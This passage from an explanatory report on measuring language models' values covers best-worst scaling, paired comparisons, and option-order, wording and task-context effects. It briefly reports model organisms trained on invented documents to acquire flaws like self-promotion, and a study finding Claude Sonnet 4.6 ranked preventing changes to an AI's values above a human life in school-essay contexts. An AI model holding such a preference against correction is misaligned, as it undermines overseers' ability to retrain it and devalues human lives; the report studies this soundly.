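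Arcadia Alignment found that decisiveness rises with capability within model families, though across families the trend is uneven among the most capable models. Decisiveness fell in most of the "model organisms" they tested, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it. Nutter and colleagues measured the drop with 12,500 actively chosen comparisons among 500 items and an equal-variance Thurstonian model. They trained models on invented documents to give them a particular behaviour, such as self-promotion. Training the finished chat model this way lowered decisiveness from 0.65 to 0.33 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.85 to 0.42 for Llama-3.3-70B, averaged over four behaviours. When they instead trained an earlier version of each model and transferred the changes to the finished one, decisiveness was 0.45 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

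## Best-worst choices, and how the four designs compare

Comparing every pair of values takes many questions when the list is long, and ranking the whole list requires many judgments in a single answer. Best-worst choices are a compromise, in which the respondent sees several items, usually four, and picks the most and the least important. According to *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017), Jordan Louviere developed the method in 1991, building on earlier work in mathematical psychology by Anthony Marley and Duncan Luce. Market researchers often call it MaxDiff.

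### Building the questions

When a question shows four values, one best-worst answer gives the order of five of the six pairs. For example, if a model picks harm avoidance as most important and fairness as least important, then harm avoidance ranks above the other three values, and honesty and autonomy both rank above fairness. Only the order of honesty and autonomy is still unknown. In general, one answer about *k* items gives the order of 2*k* − 3 of the *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, or seven of ten when *k* = 5.

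These five results give less information than five separate paired answers, because they all follow from two picks. If the model makes an unusual choice and picks fairness as most important, that one pick reverses the results for all three pairs that include fairness. A best-worst question about four values has only 12 possible answers, compared with 32 possible combinations for five separate paired questions.

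The usual recommendation is 1.5 to 2 sets per item, so 20 values need 30 to 40 sets of four. With 40 sets, each value can appear exactly eight times. The longer the list, the more queries this saves compared with asking about every pair. Fifty items make 1,225 pairs, but *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* scores 50 items with only 50 sets. Chawla and colleagues needed 9,800 queries for that many pairs, whereas 100 sets of four, each asked in four orders and four wordings, would need 1,600.

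Ideally, every pair of values also appears together equally often. Marley, Flynn and Louviere (2008), in *Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice*, note that researchers often use balanced incomplete block designs for this. For 20 values in sets of four, exact balance takes at least 95 sets. If a program fills 40 sets at random, about a quarter of the pairs never appear together. Adding one more value can make exact balance possible with far fewer sets, because 21 values fit into 21 sets of five, with each value appearing five times and each pair once. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* describes a survey of people's values that uses this layout.

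Each value should also appear in each position equally often. Rotating the order ABCD to BCDA, CDAB and DABC achieves this, but A still comes before B in three of the four orders. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB balance position with the same number of queries, and they also put each value ahead of every other value half the time.

### From counts to scores

The simplest score for a value is

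(times most important − times least important) / (times shown).

It runs from −1, for a value the model always picks as least important, to +1, for one it always picks as most important.

A statistical model called the maxdiff model connects these counts to strengths like those in the running example. Marley and colleagues define it by the probability that the chooser picks *x* as best and *y* as worst from a set:

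P(x best, y worst) = (α<sub>x</sub>/α<sub>y</sub>) / Σ<sub>r≠s</sub> (α<sub>r</sub>/α<sub>s</sub>).

The probability of each answer is thus proportional to the ratio of the two strengths. For strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the twelve ratios add up to 24.125, so the answer "harm avoidance most, fairness least", with a ratio of 8, has a probability of 33%. The reverse answer, with a ratio of 1/8, has a probability of 0.5%. Adding up the answers that involve each value gives its expected score.

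| Value | Probability of most important | Probability of least important | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm avoidance | 0.580 | 0.036 | +0.54 |
| Honesty | 0.269 | 0.114 | +0.16 |
| Autonomy | 0.114 | 0.269 | −0.16 |
| Fairness | 0.036 | 0.580 | −0.54 |

Such a simple score works because, if the maxdiff model holds, the differences between the items' best and worst counts contain all the information that the answers provide about the latent scores. Under the model, the log-likelihood of one answer is the latent score of the best item minus that of the worst, minus a term that depends only on which items were shown. In the sum over all answers, each latent score is therefore multiplied by the number of times its item was chosen as best minus the number of times it was chosen as worst. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also cite evidence that counting gives results similar to those of more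 elaborate statistical models.

Fitting the strengths still has two advantages over using count scores. First, the count score is only roughly an interval scale. In the example, neighbouring latent scores are all 0.69 apart, but the count scores are 0.39, 0.31 and 0.39 apart. Second, in an incomplete design, a value gets a higher count score if it happens to appear in sets with weak values, and fitting corrects for this.

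Maxdiff strengths are not interchangeable with Bradley–Terry strengths. With two values, the maxdiff formula squares the Bradley–Terry odds, so honesty at 4 and autonomy at 2 would give honesty 80% of the choices instead of 67%. Much of the available software fits a slightly different model, in which the chooser first picks the best item with probability equal to its share of the total strength, then picks the worst of the remaining items with probability proportional to 1/α. This model agrees with Bradley–Terry for pairs, and it resembles what a language model does when it writes "most" before "least". Its expected scores in the example are 0.49, 0.15, −0.14 and −0.50, so the choice of model makes little difference to counting, but it matters a great deal when comparing strengths across designs.

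Count scores can also mislead when comparing models, because they always add up to zero when every value appears equally often. Suppose a second language model has the same strengths as the first, except that fairness is 8 instead of 1. Honesty's score falls from +0.16 to −0.08, although its strength relative to harm avoidance and autonomy has not changed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) gives this constant sum as a reason not to compare respondents by their counts, and instead fits a Thurstonian model to graded paired answers. Fitted strengths would show the same gap between honesty and autonomy for both language models.

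### Reliability in people

Most of the evidence for best-worst choices comes from people. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had crowd workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were, either by rating each one from −4 to 4 or by picking the most and least positive of four. They collected the same number of answers in both formats, split each format's answers into two random halves, scored each half separately and correlated the scores. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings, and best-worst choices needed only 30% as many answers to reach 0.95. The difference was much larger for difficult items such as positive phrases containing a negation (for example, "nothing wrong"), where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst choices and 0.17 for ratings.

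Ratings are noisy partly because one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 8. This is less of a problem when a single language model answers repeatedly, so the advantage of best-worst choices over ratings may be smaller there. A model's answers can also be highly reliable without measuring anything useful, because at temperature 0 it can repeat the same arbitrary answer almost every time.

Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) compared ranking with best-worst choices for measuring values in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*. About 100 people ranked ten of Schwartz's values twice in one sitting, and another 100 answered best-worst questions about the same values twice. Kendall's τ between the two occasions averaged 0.47 for rankings and 0.69 for best-worst choices. The rankings were least stable in the middle. The value in sixth place changed 81%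 of the time, compared with 54% for first place.

Some of that advantage may come from things other than the best-worst format. Each person's best-worst scores combined 22 picks from 11 sets, and averaging over more answers reduces noise in any format. The two best-worst surveys together took people 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 4.6 minutes for the two rankings. The order of the values within each best-worst set was fixed, while the list for ranking was shuffled, so people who answered partly by position would have looked more consistent in the best-worst task. Best-worst scores also allow ties, which remove some of the hardest pairs from the comparison.

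Changing the labels had a larger effect than changing the format, so a more reliable format does not make up for ambiguous items. When the second survey replaced names such as "benevolence" with descriptions such as "helpful, honest, forgiving", or the reverse, τ fell from 0.82 to 0.41 for best-worst choices and from 0.55 to 0.31 for rankings.

The survey in this experiment reused the best-worst design from Lee, Soutar and Louviere's *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*. Its 11 sets contain five or six values each, every value appears six times, and every pair appears together three times. Lee and colleagues gave the best-worst survey to 404 people and Schwartz's original rating survey to another 202. In the rating survey, eight of the ten values had average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, and four values tied at 4.36. The best-worst scores ranged from +0.40 for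 benevolence to −0.55 for power. They also matched the theoretical order of the values around Schwartz's circle better, with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.73 for the ratings.

The best-worst version took 12 minutes less, probably in part because it covered only 30 of the survey's 57 items. Lee and colleagues also asked how often people did each of 20 things that the theory links to particular values. Raw ratings produced 86 significant correlations between a value and a behaviour that should go with a different value, while best-worst scores produced 28. Adjusting the ratings for each person's average reduced their number to 20. Best-worst choices therefore predicted behaviour about as well as ratings with this simple correction.

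### Language models as best-worst judges

Researchers have mostly used best-worst questions to have language models judge texts. In *You are an expert annotator*, Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, judge how strongly tweets expressed joy, anger, fear and sadness. The average correlation between its scores and those of human judges was 0.78 for best-worst choices, 0.77 for paired choices on a smaller sample, 0.66 for the best rating scale when the model rated four tweets at once, and 0.62 for the best rating scale when it rated them one at a time.

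The human scores in that test also came from best-worst choices, which favours the same format. Bagdon and colleagues also tested news headlines that people had rated from 0 to 100. Best-worst choices did slightly better than ratings when each prompt asked about one emotion (0.68 against 0.67), but ratings did better when it asked about all six (0.73 against 0.69). Licht and colleagues also found some support for ratings. They took texts that a model's direct ratings and people's paired choices had put in clearly different orders, and asked four annotators, two of them from the research team, to compare a sample again. The annotators agreed with the model's ratings in the vast majority of cases.

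Two practical details from Bagdon and colleagues apply to measuring values. They asked the model about new sets rather than treating repeated answers to the same set as if they came from different people. Raising the number of sets from two to twelve per tweet improved the correlation only from 0.781 to 0.789. They also repeated each question until the model named two different tweets. GPT-3.5 gave only 388 unacceptable answers to about 200,000 questions, but almost 10% of Llama 2's answers were unacceptable. In a study of values, repeating a question until the model answers would hide refusals, so the experimenter should count each failure before asking again.

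Best-worst questions also appear in work on how people judge models and how well models imitate people. In *Sycophantic Praise*, by Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), two of the researchers used them to grade how strongly models' sentences praised the user. Ipsos' *The Viability of Large Language Models for Conjoint and MaxDiff Analysis* describes a test of models as substitutes for consumers in market research, with more than 250,000 generated responses. A model that imitates a shopper well may still have different priorities when it answers as itself.

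Best-worst choices have rarely been tested as a measure of a model's own values. Recent studies of models' preferences tend to use paired choices, such as between tasks (Wang and colleagues) or between people, companies and countries (the Center for AI Safety). Best-worst choices have worked well with people and in text annotation, which is a reason to try them on models' values, but a pilot should first check that they give the same ordering as paired choices.

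### "Least important" and "most important"

The maxdiff model assumes that the same strengths govern both the best and the worst pick. A language model could break this assumption in several ways. It may have learned to affirm every value it sees, so that it readily names the most important value but refuses to name a least important one. It may also interpret "least important" as "least relevant to morality" and pick efficiency whenever it is an option, regardless of how it would choose between efficiency and another value directly.

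Annotation studies show that the two picks can differ in reliability. Haider, Perschl and Rehbein (2025), in *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling*, gave models and people sets of four reports by nineteenth-century Bavarian foresters and asked which described the most and the least common animal. They measured agreement between models and people with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4 agreed with people less on the "most" pick (0.54) than on the "least" pick (0.62), while DeepSeek-V3 agreed about equally on both (0.60 and 0.62). Haider and colleagues suspect that the texts made the rarest animal easier to identify, so the difference may not reflect a general tendency of models.

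An experimenter can test whether the same strengths govern both picks by comparing the two sets of counts. If they do, ranking the values by "most important" picks should give the reverse of ranking them by "least important" picks, apart from sampling noise. It also helps to ask for the two picks in separate conversations, or to reverse the order in which the prompt asks for them. If the "least" picks change when the model hasn't already made a "most" pick, the first answer was influencing the second.

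Marley and colleagues prove a stricter condition. Under the maxdiff model, the product

P(x best, y worst) × P(y best, x worst)

must be the same for every pair in a set. In the example, harm avoidance and fairness give ratios of 8 and 1/8, while honesty and autonomy give 2 and 1/2, and both products equal 1 before dividing by the common total squared. If the "least" picks followed separate strengths β, the product would be proportional to α<sub>x</sub>α<sub>y</sub>/(β<sub>x</sub>β<sub>y</sub>). With three or more values, this is constant only if β is proportional to α. The test needs a large sample, because the rarest answer in the example comes up only about five times in 1,000.

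The results should also include how often the model picked each value as most important and as least important. A value may score 0 because the model never picks it or because the model picks it equally often as most and least important. Liang and colleagues found that people left an average of 2.3 of the ten values unpicked. A value whose worth varies, such as loyalty in the Thurstonian example, could also score 0 after many picks in both directions.

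### The four designs side by side

The table compares the designs for a list of 20 values. The number of free lists or rankings is enough to estimate, with a standard error of 0.05, how often one value comes before another if the true share is two-thirds. The numbers for the other two designs assume ten samples of each prompt.

| Design | Answers for 20 values | Main assumptions | Exposure to position | What it can reveal |
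|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free list | 90 lists naming both values of a pair, so more in total | Values that come to mind early matter more, and the coders merge synonyms correctly | No options on show, but earlier words influence later ones | Values that the experimenter did not think of |
| Fixed-set ranking | 90 lists | The same strengths govern every place in the ranking (Plackett–Luce) | High, because the model may copy the order of a long list | A rough order of the whole set at low cost |
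| Paired choice | 3,800 (190 pairs, two orders, ten samples) | One latent score per value, if the experimenter fits a scale | Two positions, which are easy to balance and estimate | Choice probabilities for every pair, and cycles |
| Best-worst choice | 1,600 (40 sets, four orders, ten samples) | The same strengths govern both picks, and the other values on show do not alter them | Four positions and two picks, so more effects to estimate | A scale for long lists, and values that the model picks at both extremes |

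The designs differ in how much evidence each answer provides. Ninety rankings put each pair in order 90 times, while in the paired design the model compares each pair only 20 times. But the choices within one ranking are not independent. The designs differ much less in the number of values the model has to write than in the number of answers: 1,800 values for the rankings, 3,200 for the best-worst choices and 3,800 for the paired choices. For a model that reasons at length before each reply, however, the number of answers may determine most of the computation.

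If the model exposes its token probabilities, the 190 pairs in two orders need only 380 queries per wording. Token probabilities work less well for best-worst questions, because the probabilities for the first label cover only the "most" pick, and those for the "least" pick depend on what the model has already written.

As with rankings and pairs, balancing positions preserves the order of best-worst scores but not the size of the gaps between them. If half the time a model picks the first option as most important and the last as least important, regardless of what they are, the expected best-worst scores in the running example shrink from ±0.54 and ±0.16 to ±0.27 and ±0.08. A fit to paired choices can account for this kind of position bias with one term, as Wang and colleagues' does, but a best-worst fit needs separate terms for the most-important and least-important picks, with up to three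 for each when there are four positions.

The designs differ most in how they can reveal cycles. A single best-worst answer, like a single list, cannot contain a cycle, but several answers together can. A language model may put honesty above autonomy in one set, autonomy above fairness in another, and fairness above honesty in a third. However, each set also contains other values, which may have changed the choice. Marley and colleagues describe a version of the maxdiff model in which the set affects how decisive choices are but not the order of the strengths. Only a full table of pairs tests transitivity directly, because it includes every pair and presents each one without other values.

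### Choosing a design by purpose

An experimenter who does not yet know which values to test in a model should start with free answers and then draw up a fixed list from them. *Evaluating AI Alignment in Eleven LLMs through Output-Based Analysis and Human Benchmarking* (2025) first grouped the values in eleven models' responses into recurring themes, then had the same models rank those themes. The rankings were stable and differed systematically between models.

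Shuffled rankings of a fixed set are enough for a quick check of whether a new version of a model still ranks the same few values highest. They are a poor basis for claims about the middle of the list, where sampling noise and the influence of earlier places are both greatest.

Paired choices are the best default for up to about 20 values. They show whether the model's preferences are consistent enough for a scale to make sense, and they are the only sound design for testing a claim about transitivity. They also suit long items, such as descriptions of cases where values conflict, because the model has to compare only two at a time. A best-worst question with four detailed cases is long, and the model may respond to whichever detail stands out.

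Best-worst choices suit lists of 50 or more short items, where asking about every pair would take too many questions. The main alternative is to choose informative pairs as the answers come in, as Mazeika and colleagues did. This keeps each question simple, but the experimenter must refit the scores between rounds, whereas they can write all the best-worst sets in advance. Before relying on best-worst choices for a particular model, the experimenter can ask about all 45 pairs of ten of the values, in both orders. With ten samples of each question, this takes 900 answers and shows whether the pairs and the best-worst sets rank those values the same way.

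Best-worst choices and pairwise comparisons work well together for ranking the most important values precisely. Best-worst choices can first reduce a list of 50 values to the top six. Those six make only 15 pairs, so sampling each pair 50 times in each order takes 1,500 answers. This estimates each pair's choice probability, for the wording used, with a standard error of at most 0.05.

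## Effects of option order, wording and task

Averaging over both option orders can hide how a model chose. The table shows three models choosing between honesty and autonomy, with each value appearing as option A in half the prompts. Their averages are almost the same, although they behave very differently.

| Model's behaviour | Picks honesty when it is option A | Picks honesty when it is option B | Average |
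|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Prefers honesty 2 to 1, but being option A multiplies an option's odds by 20 | 98% | 9% | 53% |

### Position and indifference

When a model answers "A" whichever option is listed first, Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a sign of indifference, because a forced choice offers no way to say "neither" and the model may settle on a fixed letter instead. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when they asked whether it would prefer $3,000 or a car. It picked the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. In a small sample of pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o often favoured "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

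As further evidence, the researchers report that fitted utilities predicted held-out choices much better across a wide range of models when they averaged over both option orders. If always choosing A means indifference, averaging gives the correct probability of one half, which would explain the improvement.

But averaging cancels much of a position advantage whatever its cause. The fit would also improve if the model had real preferences and a separate habit of favouring the first option. The last row of the table describes such a model, whose average of 53% looks like near-indifference. Averaging the log odds instead of the percentages recovers its 2 to 1 preference:

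(ln 40 + ln 0.1) / 2 = 0.69 = ln 2.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses this correction throughout. The correction requires choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. If a model answers "A" in every trial, the sampled answers cannot show whether it has a weak underlying preference.

The same work provides the most direct evidence on the dispute. Seven open-weight models chose between investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk, with each pair shown in both orders. When one portfolio was better on both counts, position determined the choice in none of 1,260 comparisons. When a higher return came with a higher risk, position determined the choice in 14% of comparisons. This rose to 42% when the two portfolios had equal utility under the model's fitted preferences.

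Models rely on position mainly when the options are close, as the indifference argument predicts. But a choice decided by position is much weaker evidence that the model is indifferent. A constant bias toward the first option would produce the same pattern, because it changes the choice only when the utility gap between the options is smaller than the bias.

A better test of indifference is to improve one option slightly. A model that is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should prefer $3,300 to the car in both orders. If it answers "A" in both orders at every sum from $2,000 to $5,000, it cannot be exactly indifferent at all of them, provided it prefers more money to less. Either the order of the options is overriding a real preference at some of those sums, or the preference is too vague to settle the choice. The published example includes only three sums, so it doesn't show how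 wide this range is.

Another approach is to add a neutral answer option. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tried this with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that models value lives in some countries more than in others. The model's answers produced a hierarchy of countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but the scores were more uniform on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. The forced choice may therefore have turned weak leanings into a ranking. However, a model may also pick the midpoint because it was trained to treat "all lives are equal" as the safe answer, so more uniform scores do not necessarily mean that it values lives more equally.

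### How much order matters in recent tests

Published figures on order effects vary widely. Chen and colleagues reversed the two options in their Reddit dilemmas and found that about 92.5% of the choices by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed the same. Wasson and colleagues found that reversal changed the ranking of moral principles, or whether a ranking existed at all, in 26 of 30 sets. These results are compatible because a few flipped choices between closely ranked items can change a ranking even when most choices stay the same. The share of unchanged choices also depends on how many close pairs the test contains.

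*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) shows that option order can reverse a conclusion. It reanalyses experiments in which models chose between texts, some of them written by models. Across 27 runs, position decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. Llama 3.1 70B picked its own product descriptions in 63% of trials, about 20 percentage points less often than it picked those of other models. Position decided 72% of the items with its own descriptions and only 26% of the others, which pulled its own share towards one half and made it appear to dislike its own writing. Among the items where it made the same choice in both orders, it picked its own text 83% of the time, 2 percentage points more often than other models' text.

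Discarding the choices that flip when the options are reordered removes the close calls, so the remaining preferences look stronger than they are. It is better to keep all the answers and report how often the model picks each value when it is listed first, how often when it is listed second, and what share of pairs have a different winner in each order. Readers can then distinguish a model that chooses at random from one that always picks the same letter.

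Reporting a single position term is not enough, because position effects vary. In the portfolio experiment, Qwen3 8B's estimated position term was +0.30 in log odds for one selection of portfolio pairs and −0.97 for another, so the advantage moved from the first option to the second. Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B had larger position terms when they reasoned before choosing. Llama's rose from 0.17 to 2.63, about fifteenfold, while its sensitivity to the portfolios' utility rose only about fivefold. All four models in the reasoning test were small, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

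In these portfolio prompts, the first option was always called "A", so the estimates combine the effect of position with the effect of the letter. An experimenter can separate the two effects by assigning labels at random, as Chawla and colleagues did, or by sometimes printing option B above option A.

### Wording, labels, language and temperature

The case for stable utilities rests partly on a set of robustness checks in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini several times, changing one feature of the prompt each time:

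- the language, with seven including Arabic, Chinese and Russian
- capital letters, punctuation, spacing and typing errors
- the phrasing of the question, such as "Which option do you prefer?"
- the labels, such as A and B, Red and Blue, or 1 and 2
- long extracts from software engineering tasks before the question

The utilities from every pair of versions were highly correlated, with correlations far above those for random utilities.

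In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked open-weight models 206 questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important family is. They compared three ways of reading an answer: the probability of the first token, the probability of the whole answer, and the text the model wrote. Under all three, the models' preferred answers often changed when the researchers altered the prompt style, reversed the labels or replaced letters with numbers. Averaging over several prompt styles did not remove the effects of order and labels. Some models also put more probability on the token for "A" with a space before it than on "A" alone, and reading the wrong one could change more than half of the answers.

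*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* reaches a similar conclusion with ten survey questions and 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in mid-2026. For each model and question, it calculates

(σ<sub>seed</sub> + σ<sub>prompt</sub>) / σ<sub>culture</sub>,

where the σ's are the standard deviations of the answers between repeats of one prompt, between 30 wordings, and between the average answers of different models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. In those cases, noise and wording together exceeded the typical difference between models. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on a map of world cultures, about as far as the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

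A model can have a high ratio even when its answers are fairly stable. If all 12 models give nearly the same answer to a question, the denominator is small, and even slight variation produces a ratio above 1. The ratio is the right check for a claim that one model values tradition more than another. Checking a claim about the order of values within one model requires comparing the effect of wording with the gaps between that model's values.

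The question format explains part of the disagreement between the two sets of studies. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured ten of Schwartz's values in ten models, including Grok-4 and Claude Sonnet 4, with a questionnaire and with 15,000 questions about what to do in everyday situations. Each prompt had five versions. The standard deviation between versions was 9.3% of a value's average score on the questionnaire, but only 2.5% for choices between actions. The second figure describes totals over thousands of questions, so changes on individual questions could cancel out. For each model, the correlation between questionnaire scores in English and Chinese was between 0.954 and 0.991.

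Temperature has had little effect on rankings in these studies. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference in how often four models chose each value at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Mazeika and colleagues report correlations above 0.99 between average utilities at different temperatures, and found that the number of samples per prompt mattered more for GPT-4o. But temperature mainly changes the size of the gaps between scores, and a correlation cannot detect this because it stays the same when all the gaps grow or shrink by the same factor.

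### Why a high correlation can hide reshuffling

A correlation over all items depends mostly on the items that are far apart. Suppose a list contains 50 outcomes in five groups of ten, from catastrophes at the bottom to great benefits at the top. Under every wording, the model puts the groups in the same order, but within each group it puts the outcomes in a completely random order. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the positions of the items in two rankings, would still average

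1 − (10² − 1)/(50² − 1) = 0.96.

Wording would still matter in this example despite the correlation of 0.96, because the model would have no stable order among the ten outcomes in any group. Mazeika and colleagues' correlations have the same limitation, because their 500 outcomes are just as varied. The correlations are good evidence that the broad order survives a change of wording or language, but much weaker evidence that the order of closely ranked outcomes does. A list of value words such as honesty, fairness and autonomy may consist almost entirely of closely ranked items.

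In the portfolio experiment, all seven open-weight models chose consistently under each of three wordings whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, picking that portfolio every time. But the experiment was meant to measure the penalty each model placed on risk, and for Llama 3.1 8B this penalty varied sixtyfold across the wordings. It was 0.0091 with the standard wording, 0.0058 with a rephrased instruction and 0.00015 when the prompt presented the options as a compact table. The penalty varied much less for Gemma 4 31B, from 0.0044 to 0.0050.

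To avoid this problem, an experimenter can calculate the correlation separately among items with similar scores, or count how many places each item moves beyond what sampling noise would produce.

Some prompts are designed to change a model's value rankings. *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tried to shift the rankings of eight models using direct instructions, scoring rubrics, worked examples, scenarios, persuasion and assigned personas. Scenarios were the most effective method, and the rankings of large models shifted much more than those of small ones. Shen and colleagues found larger models more stable, but they varied labels and layout, which carry no information about values, whereas an instruction or a scenario gives the model a reason to answer differently. A capable model should ignore changes to labels and layout but may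 be right to respond to instructions and scenarios. Low sensitivity to every prompt is therefore not necessarily good, since a small model may be missing relevant information.

### Five tasks and 1.2 million choices

Task context, the job a model is doing when it makes a choice, falls between a harmless rewording and a direct instruction. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (June 2026) is the largest test of its effect. It covers Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all weaker than the best models of December 2026. Each model answered the same paired questions in five contexts: with no task, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script.

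The prompt set the context with a line before the question that named the task and a line after the options that told the model to reason within that task. The model could then write up to 768 tokens before answering "A" or "B". None of the prompts assigned a persona or told the model which values to hold. The researchers found the same broad patterns when they repeated the experiments with immediate one-letter answers.

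In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two had factual answers: which country is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy. Every model compared all 105 pairs on each question, in both orders, 20 times per context. For each model and question, the researchers then tested whether choices differed between the two contexts in each of the ten pairs of contexts. They used only the choices that agreed in both orders, about 80% of the total.

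The choices differed significantly in 111 of 300 tests, or 37%. Llama 3.1 8B was the least sensitive to context, with significant differences in 15 of 60 tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with 33 of 60. The researchers ran the same kind of test on other prompt changes for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Change, for Llama 3.3 70B | Significant tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Task context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
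| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 8 of 150 | 5% |

At the usual 5% threshold, about one test in 20 comes out significant by chance, so the temperature result is what one would expect if temperature had no effect. With only 30 tests, the paraphrase result is also close to chance. Context clearly had an effect, but the share of significant tests does not measure its size.

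On matters of taste, all five models favoured richer countries more when they had no task and poorer countries more when writing a vlog. The average gap in rank between richer and poorer countries changed by 1.9 places between contexts on these questions, but by only 0.4 places on the factual ones. A researcher who used only the bare question would have found more bias towards rich countries than in the average context.

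### Utilities and exchange rates across tasks

The second experiment repeated *Utility Engineering* on a smaller scale, with 50 outcomes concerning human lives in seven regions, sums of money, animals, the powers of AI systems, world events and the model's own fate. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in both orders, ten times per context, which gave 122,500 choices per model. The researchers fitted a separate Thurstonian model for each context and set the utility of "no change" to 0 in each.

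The overall order of the outcomes was similar across contexts. Spearman's correlation between the rankings from two contexts averaged 0.96, the same as for the invented groups of ten above, but the real rankings were more stable than those groups because the average correlation within each subject was also high, between 0.88 and 0.96. Still, 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly in at least one of the ten comparisons between contexts. When each comparison is counted separately, 21.9% showed a significant change. Outcomes moved by an average of 2.5 places out of 50.

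| Subject of the outcomes | Average change in rank between contexts | Significant changes |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 3.1 places | 34% |
| Human life | 2.9 places | 24% |
| The model's own fate | 2.7 places | 22% |
| Powers of AI systems | 2.7 places | 19% |
| Money | 2.1 places | 20% |
| World events | 1.4 places | 7% |

World events changed least across contexts, probably because they include extremes such as nuclear war, which stay far from the other outcomes in every context. The order of human lives in different regions changed much more. For Qwen3 30B, the correlation between its two most different contexts was only 0.42 on those outcomes. Claims about whose lives a model values more depend on these comparisons.

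Exchange rates changed more than ranks. An exchange rate is one outcome's utility divided by another's. The researchers calculated each rate in five contexts and compared the largest with the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest, and this multiple ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Between two typical contexts, the rate changed by a factor of 1.55. For the value of a human life in money, the median multiple was 1.89.

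These ratios can exaggerate the change in behaviour. Suppose one outcome has a mean utility of 2 and another 0.5, so the exchange rate is 4. If the second utility falls to 0.2 in a different context, the rate rises to 10, a 2.5-fold change. But if the difference in utility has a standard deviation of 1, the probability of choosing the first outcome rises only from 93% to 96%. Sampling noise also inflates the ratios, because the largest of five estimates exceeds the smallest even when nothing has changed. The result is therefore strong evidence against quoting one exchange rate for a model, but weaker evidence that the model's choices differ greatly between tasks.

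Some choices did differ between contexts in important ways. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions in the vlog context and for none in the other three contexts.

### Error or sensible sensitivity

Such shifts are errors if the context gives no good reason for a different answer. Factual questions are the easiest to judge, because a country's life expectancy does not depend on whether someone mentions it in an essay or a vlog. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices about life expectancy differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of contexts, and its choices about democracy differed significantly in eight. Where its choices differed, the model was wrong in at least one context, even if the differences mostly concern countries with similar figures.

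A model's answers on matters of taste can reasonably change with the task. A travel vlog and a school essay about culture may call for different ideas of what makes a country interesting. Value choices can also reasonably change when the situations differ in substance. In Huang and colleagues' everyday situations, for example, models' value choices about relationships and ethics formed one cluster, and their choices about careers, money and education formed another.

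The essay that ranks an AI's values above a human life is harder to defend, since the format of a text has no obvious bearing on how much a death matters. But the model may have been predicting what a student would argue or what the user wanted, rather than expressing its own priority. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* leaves this question open and points out that the measured choices depend on context either way. The cause matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the model has a stable goal, though it may matter little to someone who relies on the model's output.

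Experimenters can reduce bias by deciding before they see the results whether a shift between two contexts would count as an error or as part of the model's priorities. They can show pairs of contexts to people who do not know the model's answers and ask whether the same comparison should have the same result in both. A shift counts as an error if these people agree that it should, and as part of the model's priorities if they think the contexts differ in a relevant way.

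The bare question is also a context, so leaving out the task does not solve the problem. In the utility experiment, it was the second most unusual of the five contexts, after the Reddit post. With no task, the models wrote in a formal style close to the school essays and hedged more than in any other context. Mazeika and colleagues could still find stable utilities after adding long extracts of software work because the extracts were unrelated to the question, so the model still treated the choice as abstract. In the later study, the choice was part of the task.

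### Separating the sources of variation

An experimenter can measure order, wording and context together by crossing them, which means using every combination. The design has four steps:

1. Write several wordings with the same meaning, and choose contexts that match the tasks the ranking is supposed to cover. Include the bare question as one of the contexts.
2. Ask about every pair in both orders, under every wording and in every context, and repeat each prompt at least twice. Assign the labels at random.
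3. Estimate how much of the variation in choices comes from order, wording, context and sampling.
4. Fit the scores separately in each context, and report the highest and lowest rank of each value alongside its overall rank.

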